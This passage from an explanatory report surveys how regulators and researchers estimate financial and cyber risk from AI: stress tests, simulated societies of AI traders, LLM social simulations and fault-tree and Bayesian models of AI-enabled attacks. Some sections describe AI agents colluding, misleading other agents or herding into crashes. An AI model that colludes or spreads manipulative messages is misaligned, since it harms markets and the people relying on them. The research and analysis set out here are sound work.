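The average outcome can also mislead. Xi, Dou and Dang (2026), in *Systemic Risk in a Multilayer Financial Network*, simulated a network of banks and companies and found that runs typically ended in either limited damage or total collapse, with few results in between. If 5 per cent of institutions fail in nine runs out of ten and 95 per cent fail in the tenth, for example, the average is 14 per cent, although no run had that result. The useful quantity is the probability of total collapse, and calculating it requires a distribution of shocks as well as a network.

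### Stress tests

Regulators can avoid choosing a probability for the shock by running a stress test. They specify a severe scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculate how much each bank would lose. They check whether its capital, roughly the net worth in the models above, would stay above a required minimum. A bank that passes has enough capital to survive that scenario, provided the loss calculations are right, but the test doesn't give its probability of failing next year. The Bank of England published individual banks' results from its 2025 test in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025).

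Stress testing replaces an unknown probability with a choice of scenario, which people can discuss and change. It also lets regulators compare banks under the same conditions. The loss calculation can still be wrong, particularly if it leaves out how losses spread. Some stress tests include loans between banks but assume that bankruptcy costs nothing. Losses then only move from one bank to another, so the total is the same however the banks are connected. Battiston argues that such tests make the system look sounder than it is.

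The omitted losses can be as large as the direct ones. If a bank's external assets are ten times its net worth and fall by 1 per cent, the bank loses 10 per cent of its net worth. If it has also lent other banks an amount equal to its net worth, and those banks have lost 10 per cent of theirs, it may have to reduce the value of its loans by about 10 per cent. That doubles its loss before any bank has defaulted. DebtRank, a method developed by Battiston and others, adds up these reductions across a network of banks.

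European stress tests have missed serious problems. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, and the Irish government needed an international rescue four months later. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The 2011 test measured capital, but Dexia had trouble renewing its short-term borrowing. That problem is closer to the hoarding in Haldane and May's model.

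These cases show that passing a stress test is weak evidence that a bank would survive events outside the scenario or losses the test omits. They don't give a general error rate for stress tests. A bank that does badly may have to raise more capital, and if it then survives a recession, the test may have prevented the failure it predicted. Measuring this benefit would require comparable banks that hadn't taken the test, much as measuring the effect of an epidemic forecast requires places where nobody saw the forecast.

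The Bank of England has also begun to test the system as a whole. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), its current exercise examines how a severe global downturn would spread through private markets to asset managers, investors and banks. This is only the second time Britain has assessed risks across the system instead of testing banks and insurers individually. Such an exercise can include the feedback that occurs when one institution's response adds to another's problems, which a test of a single bank leaves out.

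### AI traders and shared models

Financial regulators worry that AI systems could make institutions behave alike, as the five banks with the same assets did. In April 2026, the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI risks. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding, where many traders act alike and amplify a fall in prices. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents which respond alike to similar prompts "could amplify volatility in stress", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026).

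*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned of agents colluding and of threats to liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy and sell. The committee has also considered AI agents that move customers' deposits and investments. If many agents do so at once, banks and regulators have less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

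Most firms do not yet give agents much freedom. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026 and described in Business Quarter, 80 per cent of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46 per cent of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22 per cent, but had broad autonomy at only 2 per cent. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited.

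These percentages count firms, so they don't measure how much trading would respond in the same way to the same news. A few large firms using the same model could matter more than hundreds of small firms using different ones. Firms can also depend on the same infrastructure. The three largest cloud providers supply 73 per cent of financial firms' AI infrastructure, according to the Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* (2026). An outage at one of them could disable many firms at once, even if their models never made the same trade, so supplier concentration needs to be measured separately from the correlation of trades.

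The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has listed 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter reports that they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. A firm can improve all of these and still buy the same model as its competitors. Haldane and May's five banks each reduced their own risk but made it more likely that all five would collapse, so good practice at every firm is not enough to limit systemic risk.

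Two stress exercises include AI, but neither tests the behaviour of AI traders. In the Bank's system-wide exercise, AI companies lose value and AI development slows. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) says the Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, mainly as a source of cyberattacks. Claims Journal reports that officials have discussed turmoil caused by AI as a subject for the next system-wide exercise but have made no decision.

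The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to study AI trading. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, puts agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, look for the causes of correlated behaviour, and examine whether the agents amplify stress. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that officials are also considering circuit breakers and emergency stop switches, which would limit or halt trading if faulty models caused a crash.

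An ordinary stress test assumes a fall in prices and calculates the resulting losses. When AI traders herd, the size of the fall is unknown because it depends on how many of them sell and how they react to one another's sales. Regulators could still choose a figure and check whether banks would survive it, but they would need a model of the traders to find out whether AI trading could cause a fall that large.

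## Can simulated populations of AI agents yield a risk estimate?

A regulator can model AI traders with simulated agents. The modeller gives each agent a way of deciding, which may be a fixed rule or a call to a language model, and places it in a network that determines whose messages it receives. The agents act on a shared environment, such as a market. The modeller also has to define failure precisely enough for a computer to detect it. Chance affects who is connected to whom and what each agent learns, so a single run shows only one possible history. The modeller therefore repeats the simulation with different random numbers and counts the failures. The share of runs that fail estimates the probability of failure, but only inside the simulation.

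### A society of traders

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this probability changes with population size. The study simulated societies of 100 to 2,000 financial agents, a few of which tried to profit by misleading the rest. The ordinary agents held portfolios, received imperfect private information, and followed one of five styles, such as avoiding risk or copying others. For 30 simulated days, they exchanged messages with their neighbours in a network and traded in a common market.

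A run counted as a collapse only if misleading messages spread widely and the market was badly disrupted on the same day. Let q measure how far the messages have spread, d how distorted the price is, and L how scarce liquidity is. The severity of a day is the smaller of two numbers:

q/0.55 and max(d/0.21, L/0.85)

The society collapses if severity reaches 1 on any day. The researchers chose the three cutoffs for the simulator and do not present them as limits for real markets.

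They ran each combination of size and harmful share 12 times. They estimated the share at which half the runs would collapse by drawing a straight line between the results for neighbouring shares.

| Agents in the society | Harmful share at which half the runs collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
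| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Larger societies collapsed at a smaller share of harmful agents, although the number needed still rose, growing about ninefold as the population grew 20-fold. A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger society, and severity fell to about a sixth when the population was ten times larger. Severity also fell with size under three rules for how the market's liquidity grows with the population.

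The transition was fairly sharp. At 500 agents, the chance of collapse rose from 10 to 90 per cent as the harmful share increased by 1.8 percentage points. The same rise took 2.4 points at 100 agents and 2.8 points at 300, so the transition didn't clearly narrow as the population grew. May's threshold for food webs, by contrast, gets sharper as the number of species grows.

The thresholds for the two largest societies are less certain than they appear in the table. Each is the highest share that Zhang and colleagues tested at that size, which means exactly six of the 12 runs collapsed at that share. If one fewer run had collapsed in either society, they would have found no threshold for it.

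### What moved the threshold

Zhang and colleagues then changed how the agents interacted in societies of 300 and 1,000 agents. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points, more than the threshold differed between societies of 200 and 2,000. Making agents follow social information more strongly had no clear effect on the threshold, even though their actions depended much more on what others told them.

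Misleading messages had to travel through several agents to make a collapse likely. When the researchers stopped the messages after one step, the chance of collapse stayed below 50 per cent at every share they tested. Market feedback mattered much less. When the agents saw prices from a matching market without manipulation, the threshold stayed the same at 300 agents and barely moved at 1,000. Judging runs only by how far the messages spread gave the same result at all six population sizes. The threshold therefore mainly reflects contagion, like the reproduction number of an epidemic, even though Zhang and colleagues define collapse partly by what happens in the market.

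Whether a society collapsed depended heavily on the type of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues tried three other types, again with 300 and 1,000 agents. When harmful agents with large audiences promoted an asset misleadingly, collapse became common between harmful shares of 0.3 and 1 per cent. When they gave false signals of interest in trading, collapse became common between 10 and 15 per cent. When they created artificial trading activity, no society collapsed at any share up to 12 per cent, and the worst run reached only 8 per cent of the severity that counts as collapse. Failure is defined differently in some of these scenarios, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who knew that 5 per cent of agents were harmful, but not what they were doing, couldn't tell whether a society was safe.

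Only 5 to 10 agents in each society ran on a language model, and the rest followed fixed rules. In the society of 2,000, language models were at most half of 1 per cent of the agents. Societies with no language models behaved much the same way, with a threshold of 4.75 per cent at 100 agents and 3 per cent at 1,000. The study is therefore good evidence about how misleading messages spread among rule-following traders, but weak evidence about populations of language models.

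### From two thousand agents to a million

Zhang and colleagues summarised their six thresholds with a power law, in which the threshold for a society of N agents is proportional to N^(−0.222), so each doubling of the population lowers it by about 14 per cent.

A million agents might one day trade in a real market, which is 500 times 2,000. If this law still held at that scale, the threshold would be 2.2 per cent divided by 500 to the power of 0.222, or about 4. That gives about 0.55 per cent, or 5,500 harmful agents.

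This figure does not estimate anything real. It extrapolates to a society 500 times the size of the largest one tested, which was only 20 times the size of the smallest. Even if the power law held at that size, the 95 per cent range for its exponent, 0.152 to 0.283, would put the threshold for a million agents anywhere between 0.38 and 0.86 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also give a narrower range, but it leaves out the 63 per cent of their statistical resamples in which at least one society had no threshold.

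The exponent also depends on the definition of collapse. Multiplying all three cutoffs by 0.9 changes it to 0.268, and multiplying them by 0.8 changes it to 0.155. When the cutoffs are raised by 10 per cent, the societies of 1,000 and 2,000 agents no longer have a threshold within the tested range. No evidence from outside the simulator shows which cutoffs are right.

A different mechanism would change the estimate much more. Zhang and colleagues also ran a standard model of contagion on the same six population sizes. Its threshold was 0.2 per cent at 2,000 agents, and its exponent was 0.692. Extending that law to a million agents gives a threshold of about 27 harmful agents, roughly 200 times fewer than 5,500. Varying a model's inputs, as researchers did with CovidSim, would not reveal that the model used the wrong mechanism.

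The power law worked reasonably well within the range of sizes tested. When the researchers left out each size in turn and predicted its threshold from the other five, the typical error was about 10 per cent. A more demanding test used only runs with a fixed number of harmful agents, in conditions where collapse was uncommon. The researchers used such runs with up to 1,000 agents to predict the threshold for the society of 2,000, and got 1.1 per cent, half the actual figure.

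A better test of the extrapolation would be to publish a prediction for 20,000 agents and then run the simulation. It uses so few language models that their cost is no obstacle, and the calls for the main experiment cost $1.62. But even a successful prediction would apply only to societies built the same way. Zhang and colleagues used the same mix of trading styles, rule for forming connections and harmful strategy at every size, and all three would probably change in a real market that grew to a million agents.

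### A bank run with simulated depositors

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) gave language models a much larger role by letting one decide for every depositor. It simulated the American bank runs of March 2023 with three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, and 50 depositors at each. In every round, each depositor saw the bank's finances, the share of customers who had withdrawn in the previous round, and posts from its neighbours in a social network. It then chose whether to withdraw, and could also write a post. The banks paid out cash first and then sold other assets at a loss of 10 to 15 per cent.

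Rajan and Ruaño checked the language model against a laboratory experiment. People chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer bank with a lower one, and then decided whether to withdraw early or wait. The researchers gave the model the same decisions many times, at three levels of fragility, without including the human results. As fragility rose, the model switched towards the safer bank, and it withdrew early mainly at the highest level. People had shown the same pattern, but their choices varied more. Giving the model worked examples made the match worse, so the researchers left them out.

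Few simulations of this kind are checked even this much, but the check covers only part of what the simulation needs. It used one experiment and only the first round of choices, before anyone had seen how others behaved, whereas in a bank run people react to other people's withdrawals. The published instructions for the single-bank simulation also told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if many neighbours were worried or many customers had just withdrawn. The researchers therefore partly wrote the contagion into the instructions, and the laboratory check doesn't show whether people react that strongly.

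Rajan and Ruaño's main result is a tipping point in the spillover rate, which is how readily alarming news about Silicon Valley Bank spreads to First Republic's customers. They report that First Republic failed in most runs when the rate was above about 0.10. Their own figures fit this poorly. With connections set from Twitter data, First Republic failed in 65 per cent of runs at a spillover rate of zero and in 85 per cent at 0.30. At 0.15, it failed in 35 to 55 per cent of runs, depending on the connections.

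Their results on combinations of channels are more persuasive. With no spillover of news, First Republic failed in 20 per cent of runs when the two banks shared some customers, in 5 per cent when customers had a social network within their own bank, and in 65 per cent when both channels were present. A stress test that examined each channel separately would have greatly underestimated the danger. This pattern also appeared when a simple formula replaced the language model.

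The simulation reproduced the order of events in 2023, with Silicon Valley Bank failing first, First Republic second and the regional bank surviving. This is weak validation because Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline and a rescue payment to First Republic. They also based the regional bank's exposure on a bank they chose because alarm about Silicon Valley Bank hardly spread to it on Twitter. The amounts and timing matched less well. Simulated customers withdrew 36 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits on average, against 24 per cent at the real bank before regulators closed it. The simulation covers about eight days, while the real First Republic survived for more than seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Rajan and Ruaño call their work a proof of concept and "not a calibrated forecast".

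### Measuring the agents first

A threshold is more convincing if researchers can predict it from how individual agents behave and then test the prediction on a group. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each group contained up to several dozen copies of one model. The researchers repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it the opinions of all the other copies, and asked which opinion it supported.

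Let m be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

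Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the opinion it prefers 60 per cent of the time. If all the others hold the opposite opinion, it does so only 3 per cent of the time, so a group that starts with that opposite opinion will keep it for a long time. If h is 0.4, these figures are 83 and 8 per cent, and the few agents that switch are enough to bring the whole group to the preferred opinion. For a β of 2, the theoretical boundary between these outcomes is at an h of about 0.27.

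De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary with 20 opinion pairs for each model. They ran each pair ten times, starting with almost every agent holding the opinion it didn't prefer. The boundary correctly separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the preferred one. The theory also predicted roughly how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, it takes to change a group's majority opinion. On one question, adding 35 of them to a group of 50 changed the majority opinion, and it stayed changed after they left, but on another question even 225 had no lasting effect.

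Conformity largely determines whether a majority can get stuck in De Marzo and colleagues' groups, but it barely moved the threshold in Zhang and colleagues' society of traders. This is probably because every agent in the groups sees what all the others think, whereas a trader can follow a message only after it arrives. The factor that matters most in one simulation may matter less in another with a different network.

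These agents also had no memory, no task and nothing at stake. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with competing interests. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for games in which selfish choices harm the group, first in words and then as computer code. Running the code takes little compute, so they could test groups of up to 256, and a developer can read a strategy and reject it before release. They then simulated users who copied whichever model and instructions had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the whole group did badly. Willis and colleagues call this analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it shows where imitation leads but not how quickly a real population would get there.

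### Can anyone validate such a simulation?

Critics argue that researchers seldom properly check simulations based on language models. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate interacting people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking judges whether the agents seemed believable, and some of the judges were language models. Most studies ran their simulation only once. None did the sensitivity analysis needed to find out which assumptions drove the results.

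Larooij and Törnberg apply a standard called operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. For example, researchers who simulate a social media site to test a new ranking algorithm often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. But realistic posts don't show when users react to one another, which is what the researchers need to know.

Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They described the agents' character either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. The choice of format changed the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with one model and by 1 point with another. Changing how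 the agents saw the history of the game had little effect, and nobody could have known in advance which choice would matter.

Simulated people also tend to be too similar to one another. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a drift towards an "average persona", and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies on this find less variation among simulated people than among real ones. This is a serious flaw in a model of risk because variation can determine whether a cascade starts, as it does in epidemics with superspreaders.

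Defenders reply that researchers can test these simulations and that some have passed. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Another team interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulated version of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later.

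These impressive results concern people answering questions separately. A simulation of a bank run must also reproduce how people react to one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents could reproduce how cooperation develops in a human group without behaving like the individuals in it. Matching a group's overall behavior is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has the right mechanism, and a simulation with the wrong mechanism may fail under new conditions. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend simulations for now only for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility may be worse than a false alarm.

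Larger simulations don't remove the problem. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a 15-step simulation of 19,235 agents that required about 275,000 calls to a language model. The paper compares its results with census trends, official statistics and market data, but still says that claims about real-world causes need outside validation.

### When the simulated agents are the real ones

This dispute is mostly about whether language models can stand in for people. A simulation of AI agents can avoid that question by using the deployed models themselves. Unlike an ecologist, who has only one copy of a lake, a company can run its agents a thousand times from the same starting point and change one condition at a time.

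Sensitivity to wording distorts a simulation of people, but it is a relevant finding when the agents themselves are being studied, for example if a bulleted list makes an agent far less cooperative than a paragraph does. Testers therefore need to use the same instructions, tools and memory as the deployed agents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also calls for tests in many different environments, because behaviour in one may not reveal how an agent decides. A company that replaces its model or rewrites its instructions has to measure the threshold again.

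The simulation also has to include the rest of the world, which is harder to copy. A bank can rerun its own trading agents, but it doesn't have its competitors' agents or their instructions, and it has to guess how customers and attackers will respond.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three current language models traded after various kinds of news, then built a market of simulated agents that made the same decisions. After one false headline, the market crashed in every run with 400 agents. The agents sold everything at nearly the same time, so the result depends on all of them seeing the headline at once, much like the false commentary in Ross and colleagues' market.

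Wang and Saxena also compared safeguards. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a false headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits that work without input from the language model prevented the crash, including under 15 variations of the simulation's settings. A regulator can learn from this comparison without knowing how often false headlines appear. The comparison could still be wrong if real traders or attackers found a way around the limits, which a simulation with fixed behaviour would not show.

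### From a threshold to a probability

A simulation gives the probability of collapse under specified conditions. To get an overall probability, an analyst has to multiply it by the probability of those conditions and add up the results:

P(collapse) = Σ P(collapse | conditions) × P(conditions)

Suppose that, in a simulation, a market of 2,000 agents has a 50 per cent chance of collapse if 2.2 per cent of them are harmful, and no chance otherwise. An analyst who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of that many harmful agents next year will put the risk of collapse at 0.5 per cent, while one who thinks the chance is 20 per cent will put it at 10 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20 even if they agree about the simulation.

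Estimating a small probability of collapse, even within the simulation, also takes far more runs. When none of 12 runs collapses, the true chance could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a collapse. If the transition is steep, twelve runs per condition are enough to locate the point where the chance of collapse reaches 50 per cent, but most regulators would want to act long before that point.

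More runs don't correct a wrong model, so researchers also need a record of real events to compare the simulation with. Large collapses of AI populations are too rare to provide one, but small failures may be common enough. The operator of a large network of agents could use a simulation to forecast how many false messages will reach at least a tenth of the agents next month, publish the forecast, then count how many do. The operator would also have to record false messages that didn't spread, because studying only those that did would repeat the ecologists' mistake of studying only lakes that collapsed. After enough months, the operator would know whether the simulation's probabilities for small failures were calibrated. The operator would still have to extrapolate to estimate the probability of a failure that reached every agent, but could do so from a model already tested on small failures.

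## Can scenarios with probabilities attached yield a risk estimate?

A simulation can give the probability of a collapse under chosen conditions, but an analyst still has to find the probability of those conditions. Nuclear engineers estimate both by writing down a chain of events from a first fault to a disaster, giving each link a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. A bank stress test also follows a chain of events, but regulators don't give the chain a probability. Some AI safety researchers now apply the engineers' method to AI, mainly to estimate the damage from cyberattacks.

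### Fault trees and event trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system can work or fail. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building then leaks 1 time in 10. The branch on which everything fails has a frequency of 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 per year, or once in a million years.

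A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and can supply numbers such as the 1 in 100 for emergency cooling. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. If each pump independently fails 5 per cent of the time, both fail 0.25 per cent of the time. If the power supply fails 0.75 per cent of the time, the chance that the cooling fails is about 1 per cent. An engineer who forgot the power supply would get 0.25 per cent, about a quarter of the correct figure.

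The method therefore assumes that engineers can list in advance nearly all the ways a system could fail. That is reasonable for a reactor, whose parts and operating conditions they know well. Jackson and colleagues argue that the assumption poorly suits advanced AI systems, which do many kinds of work in open-ended settings and can make errors that look like correct answers.

Even for reactors, the first estimates were controversial. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an article by the research organisation SaferAI, one technical adviser asked at the start, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the results, and the Commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed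 from such faults. The Commission later adopted a limit of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

SaferAI presents this history as a reason to start estimating AI risk before the methods are mature. The history is a reasonable argument for writing down assumptions so that others can criticize them. It is weaker support for the numbers, because a single accident can show that small faults matter without confirming how probable the accident was.

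### Six steps from a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adapts the engineers' approach to AI. The same team applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). In one, a ransomware attack, a criminal group of about ten people steals and locks the data of a small or medium-sized company and demands payment. The method has six steps.

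1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave up to 560 possibilities. They favoured combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past, or seemed likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into parts. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
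3. Set a baseline without AI. From past records and expert advice, the researchers assumed 10 ransomware groups, 200 attempts a year by each, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million a year.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of 40 hacking tasks that range from easy to hard.
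5. Ask experts how AI would change each part. The experts imagine that attackers have an AI system which can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss their answers and revise them.
6. Combine the answers. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each part and multiplies them. Thousands of draws produce a distribution for the yearly damage.

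The team also tested whether its reviewers were paying attention by sending one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their supporting reasoning. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the team tested only one expert, and someone who can spot a planted error might still miss one that the whole field shares.

### What the cyberattack models found

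In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, who use deceptive emails to redirect a company's payments. In the models, AI increased expected damage in some scenarios by adding attackers, and in others mainly by raising the chance of success or the damage from each attack.

For the ransomware scenario, the simulation gave these figures for yearly damage.

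| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task in both test sets | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. The chance of a successful attack contributed most to this spread, with a 95th percentile 34 times its 5th percentile. The same ratio for the number of criminal groups was about 16. The ranges in the two rows also overlap so much that readers can learn little from the table about how much more dangerous the stronger system would be. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the first row no longer describes the best ones.

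Most of the estimates came from a language model. Nine human experts estimated the ransomware scenario, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and the table uses its figures. Its probabilities for that scenario were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total damage by much more than the model predicted, in some comparisons by more than ten times as much. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, even though the researchers had told them it could do everything the weaker one could.

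In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used AI. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

This effect can be large. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Suppose the baseline damage for one attack ranges from $1 million to $20 million, with $3 million most likely, so the mean is $5.5 million. If an expert keeps $3 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $2 million and $4 million, the mean drops to $3 million. The estimated risk falls by 45 per cent only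 because the expert expressed more confidence.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Caution is also needed because the distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not the damage in a particular year. An average of $100 million could mean $100 million every year or $10 billion once a century, and a government would prepare very differently for the two. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme losses make up much of the average, and recommend modelling those separately.

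Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025) comes closer to estimating the probability of a particular loss. They asked experts about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The experts' median probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a certain AI capability was widely available. The sample was small, the uncertainty was high, and the projection depends on that assumption.

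### When steps succeed together

Suppose an attack has three steps, and each succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If attackers who manage one step always manage the other two, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The figure for each step is correct in both cases, but the results differ by a factor of 100.

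To allow for this, an analyst multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given success in the first, and then by the probability of the third given success in both. Suppose attackers who manage the first step manage the second 60 per cent of the time, and those who manage both manage the third 80 per cent of the time. The attack then succeeds 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for these conditional probabilities, so they don't assume the steps are independent. The result still depends on whether the experts can keep the condition in mind while they answer.

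The connection between the larger parts of the model is weaker. More criminals will probably attempt an attack if it succeeds more often. Suppose there are equally likely to be 5 groups with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt or 50 groups with a 20 per cent chance. If each group makes 200 attempts a year, the average is 1,010 successful attacks a year. An analyst who instead multiplied the average number of groups, 27.5, by 200 attempts and the average chance of success, 11 per cent, would get 605.

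Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this connection. The models still preserve a little of it, because each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers, and an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. A commenter on SaferAI's article thought it better to ask experts directly for the total damage, partly because the number of attacks could rise sharply if they became very profitable. Asking directly avoids multiplying estimates that depend on one another, but it makes the answer harder to check. The same commenter agreed that experts should explain their reasoning so that others can audit it.

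Adding the missing correlations quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 correlations and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified because AI abilities tend to improve together. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating 45 correlations adds 45 uncertain numbers, and the extra uncertainty could outweigh the benefit of including them.

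Knowing the correlation between each pair of steps may not be enough to work out how often all the steps succeed together. Three steps can each succeed half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, and all three can succeed together 25 per cent of the time, or never. If the steps were fully independent, all three would succeed together 12.5 per cent of the time.

### Bayesian networks

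A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. It represents dependence through shared causes, which often requires fewer numbers than a full list of correlations.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers have a very capable AI system. With it, each of three steps succeeds 91 per cent of the time, and without it 1 per cent. Overall, each step succeeds 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10 per cent, of the time, as in the earlier example. The chance that all three succeed is

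0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 7.5%

This is 75 times the figure for independent steps. The network needs only seven numbers, one for the AI system and two for each step.

An analyst can also update the network with new evidence. If defenders see the first step succeed, the probability that the attackers have the capable system rises from 10 to 91 per cent, and the probability that the second step will succeed rises from 10 to about 83 per cent.

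In January 2026, three of the researchers who wrote the workshop paper, and others, proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when a cyber threat has become intolerable. They start from the system as a whole, including its defences, and calculate the probability that the threat crosses a limit. Crossing it could lead a regulator to order an audit or a pause in releasing the AI system. Murray and colleagues start from particular attacks instead, but they also use a Bayesian network to combine the steps of those attacks.

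Large networks are hard to fill in. If every event either happens or doesn't, an effect with three direct causes needs 8 probabilities and an effect with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities, since there are few records of AI-assisted attacks.

A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, which is its main limitation for modelling interacting systems. Successful attacks lead companies to strengthen their defences, and stronger defences make attacks less successful, but the network can't have arrows running in both directions. A modeller can avoid this by copying the network for each week, so that this week's attacks affect next week's defences. Over a year, a network with ten parts becomes one with 520, and someone has to estimate how each week depends on the one before. If attackers and defenders also change how they respond to each other, as the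 retailer's two purchasing agents did, estimates from the first week won't be accurate for the last.

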